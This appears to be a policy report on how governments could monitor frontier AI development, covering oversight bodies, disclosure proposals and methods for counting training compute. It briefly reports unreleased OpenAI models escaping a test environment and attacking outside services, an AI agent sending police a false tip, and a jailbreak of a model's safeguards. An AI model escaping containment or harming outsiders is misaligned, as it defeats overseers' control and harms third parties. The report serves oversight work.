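# Measuring frontier AI development for government: tracking training runs and bringing the evidence to officials

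## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and why they do not know it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train them. Under proposals for government monitoring of frontier AI, which a few states have partly put into practice, officials would track this work as they track prices or infectious disease. Much of the discussion is about large training runs. A training run is the computing job that uses data to set a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs.

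Governments may one day restrict a frontier AI model, buy it or defend a power grid against it, so they have an interest in knowing that it exists, preferably before its release. Officials currently depend on developers for most of what they know about these models.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers first gather text, images and other material on an enormous scale, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and secure chips for training. Outsiders can see some of this, because data centres are large and costly and listed companies report their capital spending, but they cannot see which model the chips are for or when training will start.

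Next, in pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders see none of this unless the developer tells them, though a cloud company that rents chips to the developer knows how many the developer occupies.

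The developer then refines the resulting base model in post-training, which is as closed to outsiders as pre-training. Post-training includes more training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. According to the same assessment, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from ever larger pre-training runs.

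A company may use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. Staff can use it to write code or run experiments, including for the next model, a practice called AI research automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internal use as an area where the public and officials know especially little, and adds that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they sell.

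Most outsiders can first examine a model when it is released. The company may offer it through an app or a programming interface, or publish its parameters for anyone to download. Some government testers get access a little earlier, by arrangement with the company. Developers keep changing a system after release, so a test from launch day may not describe later versions.

### The information gap

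A developer that has trained a model knows what data it used, how much computing the training took, how the model scored on internal tests, how its staff use it and what has gone wrong. Officials know what the developer has published or chosen to tell them and, in a few places, what the law requires it to hand over.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the British government might monitor the field. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The Institute conceded that developers can have good reasons to withhold such details, for example to slow the spread of capabilities, but objected to private companies making that choice. Officials who lack the information are also badly placed to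 judge the reasons for withholding it.

Independent replication, the usual check in science, is of little use here because developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have begun to promote outside evaluation firms, but they can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" across the industry in areas including data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-release testing and post-release effects.

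The gap has narrowed somewhat. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several jurisdictions have written rules on transparency and incident reporting. But the frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk rather than what its tests found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the usefulness of the new rules as uncertain because they are so recent.

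Even full disclosure would leave officials unsure about some of the questions that matter most, because developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release. Governments may be better placed than developers to answer a few questions. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published when it set up its own testing body, argues that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, since these require access to very sensitive knowledge. Without that knowledge, a company may not know how close its model comes to being useful for a weapon.

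### The public bodies

This report refers often to three public bodies. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026), and the centre changed its name soon afterwards. Its tasks, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are to make voluntary agreements with developers and to run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to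 testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

The centre is small. The Associated Press reported that it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, on 24 November 2026 the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

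The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tests leading models before their release and reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries.

Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office enforces a law. The European Commission created it internally by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their providers and impose sanctions. The Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these providers since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

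### Measurement, monitoring and regulation

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Even a rough estimate can meet this definition. An estimate of a model's training compute that might be off by a factor of three is a measurement if officials previously could not have guessed it within a factor of a hundred.

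Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time so that someone notices changes. In 2018 an academic project, Gender Shades, tested commercial face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. NIST followed in 2019 with an evaluation of more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark class both as audits, which are done once or at intervals, whereas they wanted a continuous stream of such results. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the measurements must come in a common format. If one developer reports its score on one test and a rival reports its score on another, an official cannot combine the two scores into a trend.

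Neither activity is regulation, which means rules that require or forbid something, with consequences for breaking them. Inflation statistics are the usual comparison. Statisticians combine thousands of prices into a single estimate, which doesn't require shopkeepers to do anything. Central banks and finance ministries consider it when they set interest rates and budgets, and the public can dispute their choices because everyone sees the same figure. Sometimes a law ties a duty to the statistic, as when pensions must rise with inflation, but then the duty comes from the law. The AI Security Institute's published testing works in a similar way. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduces a public overview of two years of government-led tests, and publishing it placed no obligation on developers.

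The comparison fails in one respect, because shops display their prices for statisticians to record, whereas developers do not display their training compute. A government may therefore need to require disclosure by law just to measure compute, and that requirement is itself a light form of regulation. Whittlestone and Clark expected to avoid this by having officials work from what an ordinary customer could find out. Two years later the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the British government ask frontier developers to tell it when they begin large training runs, and listed mandatory disclosure of compute as an option. The earlier approach reveals very little about what happens before release, so anyone who argues for monitoring first and regulating afterwards has to consider that monitoring might itself require regulation.

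Officials mostly care about qualities that cannot be measured directly, such as how dangerous a model is, so they use easily measured quantities as proxies. The leading proxy for capability is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Larger training runs have largely driven progress in AI over the past decade. The number of users can similarly serve as a proxy for a model's effect on society.

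A threshold is a value of a measured quantity, such as FLOP or number of users, above which extra duties or scrutiny apply. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and advise lawmakers to keep the ability to change both the number and the metric. Changing the number helps when it is set too high or too low, but if the metric is no longer a good proxy for the danger, the metric itself has to change.

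### What can be measured, and when

The useful candidates for measurement in frontier AI development are inputs, capabilities, the use of AI inside developers, and incidents. Generally, the sooner a figure is available, the less directly it bears on harm.

Inputs are the chips, computing and money that go into a model. They are the only candidate measure available before training begins. A developer can count the computing during the run and total it at the end, and outsiders can estimate inputs too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Inputs are still only indirect evidence of what the finished model can do.

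No one can test for a capability until there is a model to test. Developers can test intermediate versions during training, but government testers normally have to wait until shortly before release, and everyone else until after it. DualChem, a recent American capability evaluation that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best were right about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark's developers withheld the questions from the public so that no model could have trained on them. The score is a proxy for what officials want to know, which is how much a novice with bad intentions could achieve with the model's help. Performance in tests before release does not reliably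 predict what happens in actual use.

AI use inside a developer begins once a version of a model is good enough to be useful, usually after its own training and during the training of its successor. A company could report how much of its research work it gives to its models, or how much computing they use for it. Outsiders cannot observe this use as they can a data centre, so measuring it depends more on the developer's word than measuring the other three does. It also matters for the other three, because a company whose models speed up its research could be well ahead of what its products suggest.

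Incidents, in which a model causes or nearly causes harm, mostly come to light after training, once the model is in use, though they can also happen during a developer's own tests. Some become public because they affect someone outside the company. The Associated Press described one such case, in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Others become public only if the company discloses them, as several companies did in 2026 about their models' part in cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a standing system for reporting incidents, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force will review one part of this, how AI companies report breaches and hacks, and has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar.

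## The argument for monitoring before regulating

The case for monitoring first rests on five claims. Officials lack information they need to make decisions. Collecting it is cheap because few companies train frontier models. Officials can start monitoring before people agree about how dangerous AI is, and they can stop if it proves useless. The staff and methods take years to build, so a government that waits for a crisis will not have them in time.

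Whittlestone and Clark set out most of this argument in 2021, when Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre and Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted governments to test AI systems already on the market for bias, unreliability and dangerous uses. They also wanted governments to track which research fields attract the most papers, how fast scores rise on standard tests, and how close a technique is to practical use in an area that matters to the state, such as medical diagnosis. Officials could then compare trends. If AI was improving much faster at attacking computer systems than at defending them, for example, a government could fund work on defence.

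The same data would also help a government steer research grants, compare its research with other countries' and rank products by fairness or energy use, as Energy Star labels do for appliances. Much of the proposal concerned such uses rather than danger. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the state to set the objectives and keep the core data, even if it paid universities or companies for some of the work. They thought the findings would then fit actual policy decisions and civil servants would come to understand the technology.

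They already saw computing use as an early warning. They argued that the amount of computing used to develop a language model bears directly on its potential for benefit and harm, so officials who knew where the big computing jobs were would know who was about to produce a highly capable system. They expected officials to estimate the amounts from research papers, which was reasonable in 2021, before OpenAI withheld such details about GPT-4.

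### Information that could change a decision

Information is worth paying for if it might change what someone does. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much it can be worth.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model poses a danger that would cause society a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution would avert it at a loss of 15. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), while the precaution has a certain loss of 15, so a government that knows nothing more should do nothing. If it could find out for sure whether the danger was real, it would take the precaution only when needed, for an expected loss of 1.5 (10% of 15). Perfect information is therefore worth 8.5 units, the difference between 10 and 1.5.

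Now suppose it has an imperfect monitor, which raises the alarm for 80% of real dangers and 10% of harmless models. Officials will hear an alarm 17% of the time (8% from real dangers, 9% from harmless models). An alarm is wrong slightly more often than it is right, but they should still act on it, because a 47% chance of losing 100 is much worse than paying 15. The precautions cost 2.55 on average and missed dangers cost another 2. The total is 4.55 instead of 10, so the monitor is worth about 5.5.

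False alarms quickly reduce the value of monitoring. A monitor that raised the alarm for half of all harmless models would be worth almost nothing. Even perfect information is worth nothing if the government would act the same whatever it learned, or if the information came too late for the precaution to work. Information can also save a government from acting needlessly, which gives people who dislike regulation a reason to want good monitoring too. If the chance of danger were 20%, an uninformed government would take the precaution every time, and perfect information would be worth 12, because four times out of five it would show that the precaution was unnecessary.

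The sums assume that officials know how often their monitor errs, but nobody has good figures for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. They also assume that the findings reach whoever decides. Whittlestone and Clark themselves worried that a government might easily set up a measurement body that was poorly connected to the rest of the state and produced data nobody used. They advised starting with small pilot projects for departments that already had a question to answer. Clark was blunter in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), writing that regular reports on the state of the field can feel like policy analysis to the people producing them while having little effect.

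A case from June 2026 supports both the claim that officials lack information and the worry that they don't use what they have. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without permission. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. Another company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had raised the concern, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

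Anthropic has an interest in playing down the flaw, so its account does not settle whether the order was justified. It also said that the US government and Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Sexton (2026) wrote in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials alerted by the other company had not been involved in those evaluations. If so, the government already had relevant measurements but the office that needed them did not, and more testing would not have fixed that. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that CAISI have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

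### What it costs, and who pays

The early proposals would have cost very little. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) suggested a voluntary pilot with a staff of three: a policy manager and two technical experts. Developers would send them a report on each large training run, ideally a month before it began, and fuller versions during training and around release. The report would cover the computing used, the type, number and location of the chips, and the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities.

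*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed compulsory disclosure. Each country would keep a register of models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers could ask a developer for proof of registration. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further and called for registration before public deployment. With that deadline, a company might never register a model that it uses only internally.

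Estimates of the cost to government have grown a lot since then. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million. These figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the money would also pay for testing models and advising other agencies. Still, $84 million is less than a tenth of what one of the largest training runs may cost by 2027.

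Paperwork also burdens developers, and small companies find it harder to absorb than large ones. The usual answer is to exempt the small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, varies its duties with the developer's size. One of its sponsors said it was aimed at a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exempting small developers works as long as legislators keep the limits up to date. A registry threshold fixed at the level of a 2023 model would cover more companies every year as they reached that level.

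Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a useful report contains much of what a rival would like to know. Hadfield and colleagues would keep disclosures confidential, unlike the public database in the EU's draft law of the time, and Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a few trusted officials see the full reports. Restricting access lowers the risk of a leak, though one office holding every developer's methods would be an attractive target for spies. It also prevents outsiders from checking the conclusions officials draw. IFP would prefer to publish most information, except details of recent breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know the industry's general technical trends. This seems plausible for general trends, but less so for a single company's research plans. For those, IFP argues that the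 public interest outweighs the commercial harm.

### Starting before people agree

Hadfield and colleagues wrote while some observers were warning of catastrophe and others were dismissing the warnings as Silicon Valley hype. Both camps could use a list of who was training what. IFP's report deals with a similar dispute, over whether to slow down AI research automation, and its staff say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs. They looked instead for "low-regret" measures, which a government would be glad to have taken even if the danger never came. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the five criteria. A measure should:

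1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

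Reporting on large training runs does well on the second and third criteria, since customers would barely notice it and the data have other uses. A voluntary scheme does less well on the fourth, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly has more problems to report than one that barely tests them. IFP wants companies to publish much more about their research but would not require this by law. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

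Some political evidence suggests that disclosure can attract support from people who disagree about the risks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. However, none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the reporting duties, was still waiting for a hearing, and it is linked to the more divisive question of whether federal law should override state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the act's sponsors was rewriting it after the midterm elections and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

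A government that doesn't want to regulate can also keep commissioning measurements indefinitely. Sexton makes a version of this complaint, pointing out that the United States vets cars and medicines before they reach the public, while an AI developer can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. The best reply is to decide in advance what finding would lead to what action. IFP proposes thresholds for dangerous automated research which, if a company crossed them, would prompt officials to consider moving people and computing into safety work or into wider use of existing AI. Officials would only have to consider these steps, so they could still delay. How much evidence should be enough is a separate problem, known as the evidence dilemma. The five claims support starting to monitor now, but they are not a reason to postpone a rule that officials can already justify. The claim that monitoring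 should come before regulating therefore needs a separate argument.

### Whether reporting stays reporting

Governments can abolish a reporting requirement more easily than a licensing agency, and much more easily than they can recall a model whose parameters anyone can download. Critics worry that reporting requirements will lead to a licensing agency, and the registry proposal gives them some grounds. Hadfield and colleagues say that registration need not bring any other substantive requirements for now, but they also call it "an important foundational step" towards licensing where the public wants it. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so an official with the power to remove a model from the register could take it off the market. The proposal reserves that penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures, but this is still much more power than a statistical survey would give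 officials.

Reporting without such a ban fits the claim of reversibility better. A June 2026 bill, for example, would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. A supporter praised it for doing so "without dictating how companies innovate", according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Congress would have to pass another law to turn the reporting requirement into a licensing requirement.

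The absence of a reporting law does not protect developers from intervention either. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland called this the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after less than three weeks, and neither side explained what technical changes had secured the reversal. Anthropic itself held that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

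Some effects of reporting, most obviously leaks, would be hard to undo. Mulani and Whittlestone add that developers might stop running tests that could reveal a risk if they expected officials to use the results against them. They suggest assurances about how officials may use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. A voluntary scheme probably needs some assurance of this kind. But if it went too far, officials would collect findings they had promised not to act on, and by the arithmetic above, such findings have zero value.

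### The time it takes

Clark's 2023 essay, written for the taskforce that later became AISI, warned that governments had limited time to build their own expertise. He described a team of 15 to 20 people. About half would write tests, and most of the others would keep the models running and manage the projects. Recruiting them was difficult, and officials also kept assuming, he said, that reliable tests for fairness or for help with biological weapons already existed, when developing them was slow, expensive and easy to get wrong. A government cannot buy such tests in an emergency if nobody has developed them yet.

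Since then Britain has built a much larger institute than Clark outlined, but the American centre has not kept up. Sexton puts the American centre's budget at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press reported, and considers that too little for systematic assessment.

During those years of building, officials depend on the companies they are meant to watch. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, worried that a team without technical skills would end up believing whatever industry told it, and he expected companies to capture their regulators by default. He proposed that officials run models themselves and check companies' claims about them. This helps, but officials still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. IFP would go further and post CAISI staff inside frontier companies. Staff would certainly learn more there, but they might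 also come to see things as their hosts do. IFP also proposes that CAISI fund some of the companies' safety work, which would bring the two sides closer still.

### The 2021 predictions in 2026

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Several governments adopted parts of it, so the situation in 2026 is an imperfect test of those predictions.

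They expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring by releasing technology that harmed third parties, while governments lacked the tools to respond. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose this, which supports the prediction that governments would lack tools. The incident is not evidence that companies exploit weak oversight, because the models escaped during OpenAI's own testing.

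The second prediction was that the information gap would widen until a release surprised policymakers and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". This was right about surprise and haste but mostly wrong about legislation. Mulani and Whittlestone already saw a hasty and panicked response to ChatGPT, and the Fable 5 order was certainly hurried. But that order was a Commerce Department directive to one company, not a law, and Congress has been slow. The closest thing to blunt lawmaking came from voters, who passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). IFP had warned in August that a backlash might produce such bans. Still, many people object to data centres because of their energy and water use, and better information about AI models would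 not have changed their minds.

Their third prediction, that private interests would fill the gap with their own measurement schemes, has held up best. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how far AI was speeding up its research. By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI computing a day. The company said it hoped to encourage public disclosure and help the field towards shared standards of measurement. Whittlestone and Clark expected such schemes to serve narrow commercial interests, but this one does not clearly do so, because OpenAI also said the law should require it and its competitors to track this progress publicly. Still, the answer an official gets can depend on who does the measuring. In August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its latest models had set a faster trend in AI capabilities,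 while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

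## Training compute: how it is counted and why governments chose it

Estimates of training compute vary less between analysts than benchmark trends do, because anyone who knows how a company trained a model can work out roughly the same total. FLOP counts the operations used in training, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip performs them. The totals for frontier models are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

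### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the software first runs the model forwards to get a prediction. It then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust them all. Going forwards takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Going backwards takes about four. This gives a simple formula:

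training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a well-documented example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, and that work grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the simple figure for Llama with a detailed calculation. The detailed figure was 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of only about 6%, because most of the training passages were fairly short.

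A bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The parameter count in the formula should then include only these active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, putting the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

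training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish, so language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

Meta trained Llama on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s, which gives the cluster a peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Leading models usually train for two to four months. Three months at 40% utilisation, the middle of both ranges, would come to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third more than the count from the model.

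An outsider who knew only the number of chips could make a much larger error. Two months at 20% utilisation would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and four months at 60% would give 1.0 × 10^26, six times as much. Meta has logs of the actual hours and utilisation, so it would not have to guess. The formula can also be used to calculate training time from compute. At 40% utilisation, this cluster would have taken 68 days, or about 27 million chip-hours, to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

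Even with good information, the two methods seldom agree exactly. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. The count from the chips covers everything the chips did, including operations that the simple formula ignores. It also depends on the number format. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak speed gives the wrong total. Hardware failures matter less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

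Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware-based formula, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation to estimate that an unnamed model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula based on parameters and training tokens would give the same answer only if the model had been trained on 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list with a published token count. More likely, the chips ran at well below 50% utilisation or were also used for something other than ordinary training.

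Erben and colleagues would make developers report both counts and would use the average. A large gap between the counts would suggest a miscount. The Commission instead lets developers choose any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's main threshold, could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and fall below it.

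### Why more compute usually means a more capable model

In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a relationship called a scaling law. It is usually a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. With an exponent of −0.05, for example, ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11%, and another 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. This is why people compare models by factors of ten. An error of 30% in the compute count hardly changes the predicted loss, though it can matter a great deal in determining whether a model exceeds a compute threshold.

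Doubling either a model's parameters or its training data doubles the compute used to train it, so the Commission could set one threshold instead of separate limits on size and data. The balance between the two still matters, because a very large model trained on too little data wastes compute.

There is strong evidence that language models trained with more compute reach lower loss. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 models in which this pattern is clear. But officials care about what a model can do, and the link from loss to capability is weaker. Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks reasonably well, though it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task.

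Arithmetic is a well-known case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring method. If a model gets more and more digits right but earns a mark only for a perfect answer, steady progress will look sudden. They may well be right, but often only a perfect answer is useful, and in those cases an official tracking a model's loss would still be surprised by the jump.

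Compute is linked to risk less directly than to capabilities. Heim and Koessler (2024) call it "a very crude proxy for risk" in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected these quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

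### Why governments chose it anyway

Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the most suitable measure for a first filter because capability tests and user numbers come too late. The filter would pick out the few models worth a closer look, which should then be assessed with better but more expensive measures.

They favor compute partly because it is a single number that a developer can calculate easily, and because it does not go out of date as a benchmark does once most models score near the top. Developers also know it in advance, because they have to decide how many chips to use and for how long. Erben and colleagues think a developer would know one to three weeks before the main run that the model would cross a threshold. They also propose a first notice three to four weeks before the run, when the company has settled how many chips to allocate. These are guesses from limited public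 information, but they suggest that the month's notice Mulani and Whittlestone asked for is close to the most that developers can give.

Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. To lower the FLOP count, it has to train the model less, which normally makes the model weaker unless the developer uses more efficient training methods. Heim and Koessler regard such methods as ordinary progress, not evasion, but they can still let an equally capable model fall below a fixed threshold.

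Large runs are also hard to hide. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy a cluster the size of Llama's for about six months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, such as the one xAI opened in Memphis in July 2024, could finish it in 29 days. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can confirm how much compute the run used without seeing the model or the data.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the need for an explicit exemption. How well this works depends on the price of compute.

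### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

An H100 at 40% utilisation does 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours. In 2024 Heim and Koessler assumed a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that price the run would cost about $126 million.

Their own estimate was $70 million. At the same rental price, that requires about 72% utilisation. Developers usually achieve 20% to 60%, which would put the cost between $253 million and $84 million. The rental price matters just as much. At 40% utilisation, every extra dollar per chip-hour adds $70 million, so the run would cost about $210 million at $3.

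However, Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the $126 million run of 2024 would cost somewhat less than $60 million in late 2026. All these figures cover only the chips for the final run, not staff or earlier experiments.

A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much as one of 10^26, about $13 million at the 2024 price and perhaps $6 million now. Many companies can afford that, so the argument that compute thresholds affect only a few rich developers is much stronger for 10^26 than for 10^25.

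### What goes into the total

Developers do a lot of computing besides pre-training, and regulators have to decide how much of it counts. The EU's AI Act uses a model's cumulative compute, which includes work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The European Commission interprets this as all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and exploratory research, even if staff learned something useful from them.

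Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually adds only about 1% to the compute, and that counting it would force a company to recount every time it adjusted a model. Erben and colleagues also put fine-tuning at about 1% for Llama. But Heim and Koessler acknowledged that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, even when they add few FLOP.

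The share of training compute spent on post-training has also grown. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its R1 model's training compute on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, advise counting post-training compute, but say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

Counting rules can greatly change the total for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Leaving out the games would omit more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include them, because the games depended on the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training any other program. The Commission's general rule would also include them. Language models that learn from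 their own attempts at a problem also use compute to generate those attempts.

The two disagree about synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude this computing, since synthetic data is reusable like any other dataset, and a company that bought it would have no generation computing to count. They concede that the Act's preamble mentions synthetic data generation. Under the Commission's rule, a developer could reduce its total by publishing the data, but its rivals could then use it.

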